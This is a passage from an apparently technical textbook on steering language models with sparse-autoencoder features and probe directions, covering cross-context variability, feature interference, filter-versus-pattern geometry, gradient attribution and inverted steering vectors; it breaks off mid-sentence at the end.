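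## Testing whether an effect holds from one context to another

A steering result can pass all of these checks on one prompt and fail on the next. Adding a feature's direction changes the state by the same vector on every prompt, but the later layers combine that vector with everything else in the state, so the result depends on the context. To support a claim about prompts in general, such as "this feature makes the model write about coffee", an interpreter has to measure how much the effect varies between prompts.

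### Single examples on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas to coffee.

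Other features gave odder results. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10. Steering in early layers tended to make the text chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

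Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such failures are. Each text is also a single sample. A small change in the probabilities can change the output from "baseball" to "soccer", and the probability of "tennis" may have risen a lot without the model writing it. One text is therefore weak evidence either that steering failed or that it worked. The tea and robin results are harder to dismiss because they recurred at several steering strengths.

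Their most useful case is a feature in layer 29 that was labeled "references to coffee" but was actually active on the letters "coff". When they steered against it on a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead. Someone who tested it only on prompts about drinks would probably have confirmed the wrong label, however many prompts they used.

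Testing a feature at a single strength can mislead in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma 2 2B feature that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. At a coefficient of −200, about a quarter of the state's norm, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But the share of replies written in a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed fluent. A test that only counted disclaimers would have missed this larger effect. Such switches may be rare. A screen of 50 features in a Qwen model found no other switch that produced coherent text, though much of the text in that screen was already repetitive.

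### Inputs that respond in reverse

An average can also hide inputs on which steering does the opposite of what the experimenter intended. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits and opinions, with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used difference-of-means vectors, added at the last token. For each question they computed

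$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y_-$ is the other one. They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means that it works in reverse.

In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Sampling noise can't explain these negative slopes, because Tan and colleagues read the logits directly. Suppose a vector raises $m$ by 2 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average gain is 0.5, which looks like a weak but real effect, although $m$ didn't rise by 0.5 on any question.

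Part of the variation came from the answer format. Depending on the set, the vectors often worked better when the intended answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the answer positions when building the vectors. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Effects were also weaker on average when the system or user prompt changed, especially in the Qwen model.

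These models are old and the vectors were not SAE features, so the shares may not apply to SAE features in newer models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) followed up on the Llama model by comparing vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and largely on the same sets of questions. Choosing better training prompts is therefore unlikely to remove the unreliability. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions.

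### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Tan and colleagues tracked the balance between two answers, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines the change in every logit. Its method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), ablates one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active, then classifies the set of logit changes by its shape.

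Let $\phi_c$ stand for the rest of the model, which turns the state at the chosen token of context $c$ into logits. The effect of removing feature $i$ is

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \phi_c\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - \phi_c(\hat{x}).$$

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the real state $x$. If the baseline were the real state, the difference would also include the SAE's reconstruction error. But both runs then lack the remainder $r$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so FEGA measures effects in a slightly damaged model. Keeping $r$ in both runs would isolate the feature just as well.

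The ablation always moves the state along $-d_i$. Any variation in the direction of the effect must therefore come from later computation. FEGA divides each logit change by its length, which leaves a direction $v_c$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} v_a\cdot v_b.$$

If $C$ is at least 0.8, the effects can count as a "directed ray", meaning that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction every time. Otherwise FEGA tests, in a fixed order, whether the effects lie on one axis but point both ways, fall into a few distinct directions, or vary within a space of a few dimensions. If no strict test succeeds, it tries a looser description, such as "high-dimensional or diffuse". If that fails too, it records the geometry as undefined. It assigns no shape to a feature with fewer than eight usable contexts,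 and treats most results from fewer than 32 as exploratory.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to two groups of features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which they call value-like and pointer-like. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word.

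One experiment found value-like features using prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". A learned mask picked out the SAE features that one has to transfer from a prompt about Tokyo to make the model answer "Japan" without disturbing its recall of other facts about Paris, such as its language.

For pointer-like features, one task was copying from a sequence of random words. If "enlarged" followed "georgia all berry" early in the prompt, and the prompt ended with "georgia all berry", the right answer was "enlarged". Two other tasks used arbitrary labels and invented words, and a fourth, translation, mixed both kinds. The researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer.

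These features clearly affect the model's output. In one SAE, removing the nine features for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. But their effects on the logits rarely had a simple shape. The table shows the share of features in each class for three kinds of SAE, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. It excludes value-like features with too few usable contexts.

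| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| High-dimensional or diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Directed ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Axis or several directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

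The firmest result is that rays are rare, making up 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of 10,632 value-like ones. The evidence that pointer-like effects are mostly diffuse is weaker. Only 80 of the 239 pointer-like features received a defined shape, and 74 of those were diffuse. The other 159 are undefined, which means only that no description fitted. The way pointer-like features were selected also makes diffuse effects likely, because a feature that always promoted the same word would be of little use for copying random words.

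FEGA can also understate how consistent a feature's effect is, because it gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000 of them. Suppose that a feature always raises the logit of "coffee" by 3, which multiplies its odds by 20, and also shifts every other logit by about 0.05 in a pattern that differs between contexts. The pattern has a length of about $0.05\sqrt{256{,}000} \approx 25$, compared with 3 for the consistent part, so $C$ comes out near 0.01. Yet a reader of the steered text would see a very reliable coffee feature. Repeating the analysis on only the tokens with a realistic chance of appearing would show how much this matters. The results are also limited to a single layer of a small model.

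### What a diffuse effect means for an explanation

Explaining a feature as "promotes X" assumes that X is the same in every context. A copying feature promotes different tokens depending on the prompt, so a label based on steered text from one prompt would be wrong for the next. Vocabulary projection can't show this dependence, because it produces one list of tokens per feature regardless of context.

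A one-line explanation may still work if it describes the operation, for example "raises the word that followed the earlier occurrence of this phrase". One could test this by ablating the feature in each context and checking whether the logit of that context's correct word falls. The drop could be very consistent even though the words differ every time, and FEGA would still class the effects as diffuse.

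If the effects are low-dimensional, the interpreter probably needs to name two or three effects and specify when each occurs. If no operation or small set of effects accounts for the variation, the interpreter should describe only what activates the feature and report the effects prompt by prompt.

### Interference from neighbouring features

Steering with one feature also moves the state along every direction that resembles it. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, then

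$$d_j\cdot(x + \alpha d_i) = d_j\cdot x + \alpha c.$$

Khan and colleagues examined a Gemma 2 9B SAE in which the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averaged 0.40. At that value, moving the model's state by 10 along the feature also moves it by 4 along the neighbour. Whether the neighbour then becomes active depends on its encoder direction and threshold, but the later layers receive the altered state either way.

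Decoder crowding, in which a feature has many close neighbours, increases with the size of the SAE because a larger SAE tends to split a broad concept into several similar features. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour rose from 0.39 with about 16,000 features to 0.55 with about 65,000. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests that this splitting also explains why some features that rank low in a search for a concept lie close to the concept's direction.

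The labels of neighbouring features may not distinguish them. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer and chose ten terms to fit each description. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets. Steering with any of the five would probably produce output about coffee, which would support the labels' shared topic but not their finer distinctions.

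Crowded features, those with a high average cosine to their 50 nearest neighbours, tended to need smaller coefficients to reach Khan and colleagues' refusal threshold. In the two Gemma models, the rank correlation between this average and the coefficient ranged from −0.29 to −0.55, except at one layer near the output, where there was no clear relation. The correlations were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at around −0.2.

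A classifier that used crowding and two related measures told an easy feature from a hard one 82% of the time in the best case and 61% in the worst, compared with 50% for guessing. The measures were almost useless for predicting the coefficient itself. In a Qwen model, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction", which is some evidence that the neighbours add to the push. However, they computed that direction by averaging the features under study, so a feature in the middle of the group would tend to have aligned neighbours anyway. They measured only the strength required and left side effects to later work.

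Features can also interact without being neighbours. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features in the Qwen model with pairwise cosines of at most 0.24. Steering against any one of them left recipes and instructions intact, but steering against all three at the same coefficient put placeholder codes into 7 of 72 outputs. Steering against five other sets of three features produced no placeholder codes in a total of 360 outputs. The original three can apparently substitute for one another.

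### Forecasting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering with a feature from statistics that need no steering. These included decoder crowding, how often the feature is active, which features are active alongside it, and the size of its vocabulary projection. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token. The contexts included some where the feature was strongly active and some where it was inactive.

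Duan measured two things. Stability is the average cosine between a feature's effect in each context and its mean effect over all contexts, and one version ignores the sign:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \big|\cos\big(\Delta^{(c)},\,\bar\Delta\big)\big|.$$

The side-effect score is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

On features held out from fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for the signed version of stability, and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features that changed. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest correlations. Crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features changed in GPT-2 small, but the size of the vocabulary projection was a better predictor in Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

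Duan then ranked new features by how cleanly they should steer, and compared the top and bottom groups on fresh text. Each group had 25 to 32 features:

| Model | Stability $S$, top group | Stability $S$, bottom group | Side effects, top group | Side effects, bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
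| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The forecast is useful for avoiding side effects in Llama, where the top group had about a quarter fewer, but it didn't help identify stable features in either of the two larger models. In those models even the top group's stability score was only about 0.2, so a feature's effect in one context had little in common with its average effect. This agrees with the rarity of rays in FEGA, although Duan added features and Hoang and colleagues removed them. But both measures weight all tokens equally, so they may understate how consistent the visible effects are.

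### A protocol for testing an effect across contexts

The number of prompts matters more than the number of samples from each. With $P$ prompts and $S$ samples per prompt, the standard error of an average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{P S}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between prompts and $\sigma_w$ the spread between samples from the same prompt. Suppose that a theme appears in half of all outputs, but that its rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then 96 outputs from 8 prompts give a standard error of about 11 points, and 96 outputs from 32 prompts give about 7.

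Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took 12 samples from each of 8 prompts. Treating the 96 outputs as independent gave a 95% interval of 4% to 16% for one rate. Resampling whole prompts instead gave a wider interval of 0% to 21%.

Using more prompts also makes reversals harder to miss. If a fifth of all inputs show the opposite effect, a random set of 8 prompts will include none of them 17% of the time, and a set of 32 will almost always include at least one. If only one input in twenty does, 32 prompts will miss them all 19% of the time, and 64 prompts will miss them about 4% of the time. Thirty-two prompts with three samples each is therefore a reasonable minimum, and 64 is better if a rare reversal would matter.

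About half of the prompts should come from text on which the feature is active, including text where it is only weakly active. The feature should be inactive on the rest, which should include both open-ended prompts and unrelated tasks with a fixed format, such as a recipe. A few prompts should separate the explanation from its closest rivals, as the funeral sentence separated "coffee" from "coff". Any multiple-choice question should appear with its answers in both orders. The interpreter should use other prompts to choose the steering strengths, and at least one strength should be a level the feature reaches on ordinary text. Very strong steering makes the output the same whatever the prompt, so consistency at that strength is not evidence that the feature has a consistent role.

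*Many Are My Names* (2026) takes 3 steered samples from each of 4 prompts, compares each group with unsteered output from the same prompt, and asks a language model for the one change that all the groups share. Without that instruction, the model tended to invent a separate effect for each group. But the instruction can also lead the model to find a common theme where there is none, so it must be allowed to answer that there is no coherent effect. When the explanation names particular words, measuring their probabilities directly makes it easier to detect contexts where the effect reverses.

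For each kind of prompt and each intervention strength, the report should give the median effect across prompts, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of prompts on which the effect was reversed. A confidence interval for the average should come from resampling prompts. For a coffee feature, the result might read: "At its highest natural activation, the feature made words about coffee more likely on 27 of 32 prompts and less likely on 2. The median increase in log-odds was 1.1, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0 and 2.4. The feature had no measurable effect on recipes."

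## Why a direction that detects a concept may fail to control it

A steering experiment can also fail because the interpreter added the wrong direction. Researchers often find a direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that detects a concept from a weighted sum of the entries in the internal state. Adding those weights to the state can be a poor way to get more of the concept, even when the probe detects it perfectly. This can happen even in a toy network whose state has only two entries.

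### Filters and patterns

Suppose the state is

$$x = (c+n,\; n),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is an unrelated distractor. The weights $w = (1,-1)$ recover the concept exactly, because $w\cdot x = (c+n)-n = c$. The second entry contains nothing about the concept. It gets a weight of −1 only because the detector has to cancel the distractor.

Adding $w$ to the state gives $(c+n+1,\; n-1)$. The second entry is the distractor, which has fallen by 1. The first entry is the sum of the concept and the distractor. It has risen by 1, so the concept must have risen by 2. The right steering vector is $(1,0)$, which raises the concept by 1 and leaves the distractor unchanged.

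An interpreter who checked the result with the same detector wouldn't notice the mistake, because the detector would correctly show that the concept had risen by 2. To find the side effect, the interpreter would need a second detector that measures the distractor.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses the same example for brain recordings, where the distractor might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. In the paper's terms, a filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the vector that describes how strongly the signal appears in each entry of the data. A surgeon who used a filter to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

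In another of their examples, one sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The combination reaches 0.92 because the second sensor helps cancel noise in the first.

For a single signal, one can compute the pattern from the filter:

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,\; w\cdot x)}{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot x)}.$$

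If $c$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, the first entry's covariance with $c$ is the variance of $c$, and the second entry's is zero. The formula then gives $a = (1,0)$, the right steering vector. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the entries of the state are uncorrelated and vary equally. But Haufe and colleagues note that brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated, and there is no reason to expect the entries of a residual stream to be. When a concept is either present or absent, the difference of means is also a pattern, which is a good reason to steer with it rather than with a probe's weights.

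A pattern only describes what accompanies the concept, though. Suppose $c$ and $n$ tend to rise together, with a covariance half the variance of $c$. The formula then gives $(1.5,\; 0.5)$, and adding this vector raises the concept by 1 and the distractor by 0.5.

The toy state also has the form of an SAE reconstruction with two features, since

$$x = c\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1).$$

The decoder directions are $(1,0)$ for $c$ and $(1,1)$ for $n$. The encoder direction for $c$ must be perpendicular to $(1,1)$, as $(1,-1)$ is, to measure $c$ without picking up $n$. The more the decoder directions overlap, the larger the angle must be between an encoder direction and its own decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason for treating decoder directions as the features. However, training selects decoder directions for how well they reconstruct the state, not for their effect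 on the output, so a decoder direction may still include components that later layers ignore.

### Measurement and intervention at the output

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves a version of this distinction for a language model's final state, $x$. Each word's logit is the dot product of $x$ with that word's row in the output matrix. If the model represents gender linearly, the row for "queen" minus the row for "king" should point in the same direction, $g$, as the row for "woman" minus the row for "man". Given that the next word is one of such a pair, the log-odds between the two are proportional to $x\cdot g$, so $g$ measures the concept.

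Changing gender without changing anything else takes a different direction $s$, which has to satisfy

$$s\cdot g > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s\cdot g' = 0$$

for the measuring direction $g'$ of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is one such concept, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues prove that adding $s$ makes "queen" more probable relative to "king" but doesn't make "roi" more probable relative to "king".

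In the toy example, the measuring directions are $(1,-1)$ for the concept and $(0,1)$ for the distractor. The vector $(1,0)$ meets both conditions. The detector's own weights fail the second because $(1,-1)\cdot(0,1) = -1$, which is why the distractor fell by 1.

Park and colleagues convert one kind of direction into the other by multiplying $g$ by the inverse covariance matrix of the output rows over the whole vocabulary. They assume that independent concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, and theirs is one of several conversions that would satisfy their conditions. The conversion also applies only to the final state. In the middle of the network, a direction's effect also depends on later layers, which the output matrix contains no information about.

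Their analysis also suggests caution about cosines, because the ordinary cosine between two directions has no guaranteed meaning. One can transform the final states and the output rows together so that the angles between directions change but every probability stays the same.

### When later layers use something else

A probe trained on natural text can also learn accidental correlations. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to use signs that the text is French. In the extreme case, an entry of the state predicts the output well but has no effect on it.

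Suppose that the output depends only on the second entry of the state, and that the first entry is a noisy copy of it:

$$y = 2h_2, \qquad h_1 = h_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $h_2$ has variance 1 and the independent noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. The correlation between $h_1$ and the output is 0.89. A regression of the output on $h_1$ gives the slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h_1, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(h_1)} = \frac{2}{1.25} = 1.6.$$

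The regression therefore predicts that raising $h_1$ by 1 will raise the output by 1.6, but steering or ablating $h_1$ does not change the output.

The slope correctly describes natural inputs. When $h_1$ is higher by 1, $h_2$ is higher by 0.8 on average, and the output is higher by 1.6. Steering raises $h_1$ alone. Adding $(1,\; 0.8)$, the pattern that accompanies $h_1$ in natural inputs, would raise the output by 1.6, entirely because of the second entry. A difference-of-means vector can also work through $h_2$, and attributing its effect to $h_1$ would still be wrong.

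A regression on both entries gives the correct coefficients, 0 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$, because the noise makes them vary separately. Without the noise, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would be equal on every input, and no amount of data could show which one the output depends on.

### What activations leave undetermined

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turn this last point into a general result about SAE features. They first define the quantity that an interpreter wants to know. Let $H$ be the internal state at all token positions after the first, let $F(H)$ be an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let $\Delta(H)$ be the change that an intervention makes to the state. The attribution of the intervention is

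$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how much the output changes for a small change in each entry of the state. Adding a little of a feature's decoder direction changes the state by the same $\Delta$ for every prompt. Ablating the feature subtracts its contribution at each token, so $\Delta$ varies with the prompt. The same feature can therefore have quite different attributions for steering and for ablation. One backward pass per prompt computes the gradient, and its dot product with each decoder direction gives estimates for all the features at that layer.

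Their main theoretical result is that activations and outputs on natural prompts do not, in general, determine the attribution. A case with two prompts shows how the proof works. Suppose the states are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the outputs are 0 and 2. All of the functions

$$F_t(h) = 2h_2 + t\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

fit these data perfectly, because $h_1 = h_2$ on both prompts and the second term vanishes. But steering $h_1$ by 1 changes the output by $t$, which could be 0, 2 or −5. The data don't even reveal the sign of the effect.

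The general proof extends this argument to a space of any size. The differences between the observed states span a set of directions. If an intervention moves the state partly outside that set, one can add a term to $F$ that is zero on every observed state and has any chosen slope along the intervention. Adding this term can give the attribution any value while leaving every correlation, rank test, class difference and probe coefficient unchanged.

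The result depends on which functions are considered. Guo and colleagues allow any linear term to be added to $F$, which may include many functions that no trained transformer would compute. The actual model is a single known function, so anyone who has its weights can compute the gradient. The proof also requires the intervention to leave the span of the observed states. In their experiments it nearly always did, because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven states differ along at most ten directions. A large corpus covers far more directions, and the proof wouldn't apply if natural states varied in all of them.

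### Three errors in a probe's prediction

Even when the proof doesn't apply, a probe can give the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues consider a linear probe that predicts the output from a feature's activation, and show that its prediction differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

$$\text{prediction} - \text{attribution} = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}.$$

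The Stein residual arises from curvature. The probe fits one straight line across all the prompts, while the attribution takes the slope of the output at each prompt and averages these slopes. The two can differ if the output is a nonlinear function of the state.

The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the state tend to change with the feature on natural text, whereas an intervention changes only what the experimenter specifies. This term accounts for the whole error in the noisy-copy example, where the second entry naturally rises by 0.8 and has an effect of 1.6 that steering leaves out. The term also covers omitted token positions. A probe that uses only the last token predicts that ablating a feature that is never active there will have no effect, even if the feature matters a great deal earlier in the prompt.

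The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the change varies between prompts. Ablation removes more from the state on prompts where the feature is more active, and the output may also be more sensitive to the feature on those prompts. Steering by a constant amount makes the same change on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The table adds the actual effect, which one gets by putting the changed state into the formula:

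| State, each value equally likely | Output | Intervention | Source of the error | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | Stein residual | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$ | Second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | Omitted variable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | Edit-gradient covariance | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

For ablation, the probe predicts the actual effect exactly, while the attribution is too large by a factor of two because it extends the slope at $x=2$ down to zero, although the curve flattens on the way. As a first-order estimate, the attribution is reliable only for changes small enough that the slope hardly varies. A gap between a probe and an attribution therefore doesn't by itself prove that the probe is wrong about a large intervention. Checking that requires carrying out the intervention.

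### Predictions compared with real interventions

Guo and colleagues used SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, one layer in each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, antonyms, copying a pattern and simple arithmetic. They picked features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly have picked up differences between answers.

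In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical selection method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this moved the model's state only a quarter as far. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it's only an illustration.

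Across the four models, the typical attribution for steering was only about 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. The probe therefore overstated the effect of a small push by a factor of 22 to 36. For ablating single features, the researchers checked whether each method predicted the direction in which the output moved:

| Model | Attribution for steering as a share of the probe's coefficient (median) | Correct sign for ablation, gradient | Correct sign for ablation, probe |
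|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe used only the last token, where many of the features were never active, so it often predicted zero. These predictions were scored as wrong, so the probe's worse-than-guessing scores don't show that it tends to predict effects in the wrong direction. Giving the probe an average over all positions eliminated most of the zero predictions, but it still overstated the effects overall.

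The gradient's success on ablations is more informative than its near-perfect match on small steering steps, which is expected because the attribution is by definition the effect per unit of a very small step. The approximation also held up reasonably well when the researchers steered with a feature at its largest observed activation, where the attribution had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that activation, the attribution was off by more than half of its own size for most features. An attribution is therefore useful for predicting the effect of steering at natural scale, but it gives little information about a clamp at ten times the maximum, such as the one that produced Golden Gate Claude.

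Attribution was also better for choosing features. For every model and task, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen with attribution had a larger average effect on held-out prompts than ablating sets chosen with correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients.

### Which features of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE twice, once by the dot product between the probe's weights and each feature's decoder direction, and once by the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits.

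The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features were not in the gradient's top 100. The researchers then ablated sets of features on 1,600 statements. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

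Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features did. An experimenter who judged the ablation by the probe would have made the same mistake as in the toy example, this time in a real model, and concluded that the wrong set of features mattered more.

The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Ranking by dot product also ignores how active each feature is. A third method, which took activation into account but didn't use the gradient, found features that flipped 17.6% of answers. Part of the problem was therefore using the probe's weights alone, and observation can find more effective features when it also considers activation.

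The shared features control the answer in a narrow sense. In one test, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy didn't improve. The removal took away evidence for "True" rather than making the model honest.

### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

A direction can also have the opposite effect to the one its detections suggest. A small change to the example of the noisy copy shows how. Let the output be $y = 2h_2 - 0.5h_1$, with everything else the same. The regression slope on $h_1$ is now

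$$\frac{2 - 0.5\times 1.25}{1.25} = 1.1,$$

so high values of $h_1$ still go with high outputs, but steering $h_1$ up by 1 lowers the output by 0.5. The first entry works like an air conditioner, which runs hardest on hot days and cools the house.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors like this in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They studied five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. For each attention head, they built a difference-of-means vector from texts with and without the concept. They kept the vectors that separated the two groups well, which usually meant an AUC of at least 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.) They then steered with each vector at more than 40 positive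 and negative strengths and measured how strongly the model preferred multiple-choice answers that show the concept.

Some vectors reliably had the opposite of the intended effect. One in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but the more of it the researchers added, the less the model chose wealth-seeking answers. Changing the sign can correct these vectors because they worked in reverse on average across questions, unlike the vectors that Tan and colleagues studied, which did so only on some questions.

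For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest reversals, selected three inverted vectors, and confirmed them on separate test questions. These 45 vectors show that inversion occurs in all three models, but not how common it is. The vectors also come from attention heads, and no one has shown that SAE features behave the same way.

The researchers also found a way to predict the sign without generating text. They steer one head and measure whether the outputs of later heads that also detect the concept move towards or away from the concept. If the average movement is away, they classify the vector as inverted. This was right for 82% of the 90 test vectors, half of which were inverted. They regard this movement as a symptom of inversion and don't claim that it explains why some heads are inverted.

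They then applied this check to Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. Flipping the sign for heads that failed the check improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. The experiments promoted and suppressed each concept in each model, and a language model judged the written answers. The improvement suggests that inverted heads are common enough among the best detectors to matter, so a steering test should always include both signs. If adding a direction reduces the concept and subtracting it increases the concept, the direction has a causal role, and the explanation should include the sign.

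### Detecting invented places without declining to answer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUC of 1.000. Another detector told obscure real things from well-known ones, so the signal probably reflects more than made-up-sounding names.

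Steering the model with directions that detect invented names mostly didn't make it admit ignorance. The difference-of-means vector separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it 50 times did not change refusals, though the model got two questions about real names wrong.

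A third detector did give partial control. The researchers built it from the output matrix by averaging the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding it cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals on real questions, so "failed control" in the title is too strong for this direction. The partial success isn't surprising, because adding rows of the output matrix in late layers directly raises the logits of the corresponding words.

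The paper's central measurement is the cosine between this detector and a "refusal direction", which the researchers built in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "No". The cosine was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They interpret this as a small but consistent alignment that reflects how language models separate detection from action.

The word lists themselves offer a simpler explanation. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If all rows of the output matrix had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, the detector's five words per side and the refusal direction's four would give

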